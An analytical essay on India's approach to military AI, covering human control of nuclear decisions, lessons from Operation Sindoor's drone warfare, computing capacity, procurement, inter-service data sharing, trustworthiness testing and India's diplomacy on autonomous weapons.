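In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement does not cover the information behind that decision. Russia did not join either statement.

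In *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*, Waslekar (2025) says the five largest nuclear powers point to an informal consensus on keeping a "human in the loop", but use AI for threat detection and target selection. A president can be that human and still order a launch because of a software error. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. South Asia Monitor discusses the resolution in connection with India's doctrine.

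Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

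Even a written promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether an officer has the time and information to reject a computer's warning, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its command software.

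## What would AI in war require of India's defence?

Narayanan has given India broad advice on intelligence and cyber defence, but no programme for military AI. He is most specific on intelligence. In 2013 he urged agencies to combine technical collection with human sources, and he suggested a new civilian role for the Aviation Research Centre. On cyber defence he has called for stronger offensive and defensive capabilities without naming a budget, an agency or a deadline. According to Synergia Foundation, he warned in his 2019 keynote that AI alone cannot solve cyber problems, because a badly designed system may cause more. He told the audience that the times required "4th generation skills" and hoped the experts present would find solutions.

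Nothing that is clearly his explains which AI-enabled weapons India should buy, how it should buy them or what doctrine should govern them.

The Hindu's article of July 2025, whose author the digests do not name, goes a little further. According to Vision IAS, it calls for India to reconsider its modernisation plans, revise some tenders and diversify its military hardware. PWOnlyIAS also lists high-altitude, long-endurance drones. India had already ordered 31 of these, the American MQ-9B, in October 2024, with deliveries due to start in 2029. The case for buying more is doubtful, because Yemen's Houthis shot down seven Reapers, a closely related type, in about six weeks in March and April 2025. Such aircraft are better suited to watching the Indian Ocean than to flying near Chinese or Pakistani air defences.

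### What Operation Sindoor showed

The conflict lasted 88 hours, by War on the Rocks' count. On 7 May 2025 India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps, using cruise missiles, guided bombs and loitering munitions. The loitering munitions included the Israeli-designed Harop and SkyStriker. Both can send video to an operator, who picks the target and can call off the attack. The Harop can also home in on radar signals. Some Indian press reports said India also used the Harpy, which would mean it used an autonomous weapon against Pakistani radars, but public accounts do not settle whether it did.

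India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the night of 8 May. Early examination of the debris pointed to the Songar, a small Turkish drone that can carry a gun or grenades. Many of the drones were probably sent to provoke a response, because a defender who switches on a radar or fires a missile shows the attacker where the radar or launcher is.

India's defences ranged from the Russian S-400, a long-range missile system, to the Indian Akash missile and old anti-aircraft guns. DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a press digest from India's defence research organisation, carries a report from The Hindu that recently upgraded guns had brought down Pakistani drones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the delay in replacing such guns fortunate, because they proved a cheap way to counter small drones.

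Some invented prices show why that matters. Suppose 400 drones cost 500,000 rupees each, or 200 million in all. Shooting each one down with a 20-million-rupee missile would cost 8 billion rupees, 40 times what the attacker spent. Guns that need 40 shells per drone, at 10,000 rupees a shell, would use 160 million rupees of ammunition to shoot them all down. But guns have a short range, so a country needs many of them or a good idea of where the drones are going.

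Software supplied some of that warning. The Indian Army's Akashteer network collects reports from many radars, identifies which reports refer to the same aircraft and puts the result on one map. It compares each track with known Indian flights and passes hostile tracks to a battery within range. It also exchanges data with the Air Force's command system. The network mostly automates reporting and coordination, much of which needs no machine learning.

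The Army used AI more directly to identify Pakistani equipment from its electronic signals. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni said in October 2025 that the software drew on 26 years of data and was 94 per cent accurate. He did not describe the test, so it is unclear whether the errors were spread evenly or fell mostly on new and mobile equipment, which matters most in a war.

Several official claims remain in dispute:

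- **Drone defence.** India's government said Akashteer had stopped every incoming projectile, and General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, said Pakistani drones had damaged no military or civil infrastructure, according to a headline collected by DRDO. But on 9 May a drone or its debris set fire to a house in Ferozepur, in Punjab, and a woman later died of her burns.
- **Indian drones.** Pakistan said it had brought down 77 of them. India has not confirmed this.
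- **Aircraft.** Pakistan first claimed five Indian fighters and later six. Chauhan admitted losses without giving a number. India's air chief said in August 2025 that his forces had shot down five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

In Operation Sindoor, fighter aircraft and missiles such as the BrahMos did most of the serious damage, against targets that people had chosen. That record doesn't support the conclusion, in the coaching institute Vajiram's digest of the July 2025 article, that AI and autonomous systems dominated the battlefield. The operation is better evidence for sharing radar data and keeping cheap guns than for buying autonomous weapons.

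### Computing power and foreign suppliers

In February 2026 India's publicly funded AI programme had about 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, and the government announced 20,000 more. The American company xAI had about 200,000 at a single site in 2025. Universities and start-ups also use India's processors, and the armed forces can't put secret data on a shared civilian system.

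The shortage matters less for using AI than for training it. Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, released a language model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 210 gigabytes, so it fits on three processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving 30 gigabytes for running it. A headquarters could run several copies on its own machines. Target recognition on a drone needs far less computing power. Hindustan Times' *Enabling AI to win India’s wars* (2026) discusses Sarvam and decision support for the armed forces.

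India buys its advanced processors abroad, mainly from the American company Nvidia. The factory that Tata is building in Gujarat will make chips at 28 nanometres and larger, which are good enough for many flight controllers and radios but several generations behind the chips that train large models. Under an embargo, the processors India already owns would keep working, but they would be hard to replace or add to.

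Foreign software can stop working much sooner. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the email and other services of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. A military headquarters that relied on a foreign company's online model would run the same risk, possibly in the middle of a war.

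Cheap parts can also be a security risk. In February 2025 the Army cancelled orders for 400 transport drones, worth about 2.3 billion rupees, over Chinese electronics. Hidden code in a flight controller could reveal a drone's position or ground it on command. The Week's *One year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) therefore recommends procurement rules that favour trusted supply chains and cybersecurity certification. The July 2025 article's call for more suppliers does not address this risk, because three Indian firms that buy the same Chinese controller share the same weakness. Buying from more countries also makes it harder to connect the equipment, as India already finds with Russian missiles, French fighters and Israeli radars.

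### Sharing data between the services

A targeting program that uses only the Army's data may have no record of an Air Force drone in the same place. In February 2019, during an earlier clash with Pakistan, an Indian Air Force missile shot down one of the Air Force's own helicopters near Srinagar, killing all six people on board and a civilian on the ground. That mistake happened within a single service, and three services with separate data have more ways to make it. Small drones are also harder to tell apart than helicopters.

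According to the Hoover Institution (2026), India still organises its forces in 17 single-service commands, no two of them in the same place. The government created the post of Chief of Defence Staff in 2019 partly to replace them with joint theatre commands, which would each control all the forces in one region. Pant and Ankit K (2025), in *The battlefield, change and the Indian armed forces*, judge that past attempts at joint working have had limited results. The Carnegie Endowment is more positive, crediting the Chief of Defence Staff with speeding up integration before Sindoor. Both may be right, because senior officers can coordinate four days of planned strikes by telephone and personal effort, but would find that much harder in a long war on two fronts.

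The Week's *Thinking faster in future wars* (2026) calls India's main problem in military AI institutional rather than technological. This fits Narayanan's 2013 complaint about the slow progress of the National Technical Research Organisation, and his experience is most useful on institutional problems. Common data formats and agreed rules of access cost little compared with a fighter squadron, but they require each service to give up some control over its information.

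### Buying faster

The Week argues that any product that takes more than 12 months to develop risks being obsolete. This is a reasonable rule for small drones, whose makers in Ukraine change radios and software within weeks, but not for submarines or air-defence radars. India's ordinary procurement process takes years. In 2025 the defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, said officials had cut 69 weeks from it.

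The armed forces often bypass it. Emergency rules let them sign contracts of up to 3 billion rupees if the supplier can deliver within a year. In June 2025 the defence ministry announced 13 such contracts, worth 19.8 billion rupees in all, for equipment that included loitering munitions and drone detectors. According to a report collected by DRDO that month, the Army's orders for surveillance drones and loitering munitions from private Indian firms were worth 2.95 billion rupees.

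The Carnegie Endowment considers the preference for emergency buying probably the biggest lesson of the conflict. Emergency buying gets equipment to soldiers quickly, but it tends to produce small batches of different models, each with its own spare parts and software, and leaves little time for testing. A better contract for drones would pay for regular software updates and let the Army change the radio or camera without buying a new aircraft.

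Training has moved faster. The Border Security Force had opened a drone warfare school by October 2025, according to *India bets big on drones in push for military dominance* (Krishnan, 2025). Outlook India's *One Year After Operation Sindoor* reports that the Army has also raised compact units that combine infantry, armour, artillery and drones.

India's dedicated budget for military AI looks small. In 2022 the government reported allocating 1 billion rupees a year to the Defence AI Project Agency, which funds AI projects for the armed forces. That was about 0.02 per cent of the year's defence budget. The services and the defence research organisation also paid for AI from their own funds, so total spending was higher.

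### Conventional strength and selective investment

In a speech published on his website as *National security is no longer a matter of armed forces*, defence minister Rajnath Singh argued that the number of soldiers and the size of weapon stockpiles are no longer enough. But both are still necessary. In August 2025 he told officers to prepare for wars that could last up to five years, which would take a great deal of ammunition and many trained replacements.

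The Week's *Conventional platform-based warfare has not gone away* (2026) makes the military case in more detail. Artillery remains essential, but a gun that stays in one place will increasingly be found and destroyed, so crews have to fire, move and hide. Air defence needs several layers, from long-range missiles to guns, jammers and cheap interceptors. This account is a better guide for India than the claim in some digests of the July 2025 article that physical superiority is becoming obsolete. India has to hold high ground against China, including through the winter in Ladakh, and drones cannot do that.

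India can't afford everything, though, since China's official defence budget is roughly three times as large. Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, recommends closing the gap selectively, giving priority to integration between the services and to asymmetric capabilities, which let a weaker side inflict heavy losses on a stronger one. The best investments, judging by Sindoor, are probably a common air picture, cheap defences against drones, and guidance that works despite jamming. A military language model to rival the best American ones would cost far more and add less to India's defence.

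Cyber defence should also be a high priority. In *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) call for the capacity to evaluate, monitor and investigate AI systems, in response to self-propagating AI malware seen in India and abroad. They had earlier proposed independent checks, tiered access and mandatory incident reporting. These measures are specific enough for a ministry to put into a regulation, unlike Narayanan's general call for stronger capabilities.

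### Testing whether military AI is trustworthy

In October 2024 Chauhan launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework for the armed forces. It sets criteria for reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

Software that recognises tanks in drone video, for example, may have been trained in the Rajasthan desert, so a reliability test should include snow, smoke and decoys. Security testers would try to fool it with painted patterns or corrupt its training data. Transparency requires the officer using the software to know what it was trained on and the confidence level of each result. If it fails in snow, the Army can restrict it to the desert or send it back for more training.

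The main gap is human control, which none of the five headings covers. A program could pass every test and still be used by an officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target. Evaluators should therefore test the officer and the software together, by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many the officer rejects. NDTV's *'AI-Enabled' Soldiers* asks who bears moral and legal responsibility when an AI-assisted system recommends a strike, and argues that Indian doctrine has not yet seriously addressed such questions.

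### Arming and seeking restraint

India has played a large part in diplomacy on autonomous weapons but has resisted a treaty. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the UN expert talks on them in Geneva in 2017 and 2018. These talks work by consensus, so any participant can block a result. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to collect governments' views on these weapons. India voted against, along with Russia, Belarus and Mali, and argued that the resolution would duplicate the Geneva talks. It abstained on a follow-up resolution a year later.

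India has been more willing to support discussion. It co-sponsored the UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, and in November it called at the UN for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, as Deccan Chronicle reported. It also called that month for vigilance against hacking during conflicts, according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026).

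Meanwhile, India is developing lethal autonomous weapon systems. A government press release of July 2022 included them among the areas of military AI under development, according to the Lowy Institute's *India’s military tech leap risks nuclear chasm*. Critics can fairly say that India gives up nothing by calling for oversight while it opposes binding limits.

China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines the forbidden weapons so narrowly that hardly any real system would qualify. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013 but has still bought armed drones. India is reluctant to sign a strict treaty because, if China kept to its narrow definition, Indian forces might give up weapons that they would still have to face. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because a software update can turn an operator-guided drone into an autonomous one.

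India can arm quickly and still seek restraint if the restraint applies to how it uses its weapons. It could buy jam-resistant drones and still require a person to choose every target. It could let guns fire automatically at incoming drones, within a set area and for a limited time, with an officer able to stop them. India could adopt both rules without China's consent, and publishing them would give its diplomats a more specific proposal than a general appeal for oversight. The two aims conflict if India gains speed by skipping tests or giving officers less time to judge a target, and emergency procurement creates some pressure to skip tests.
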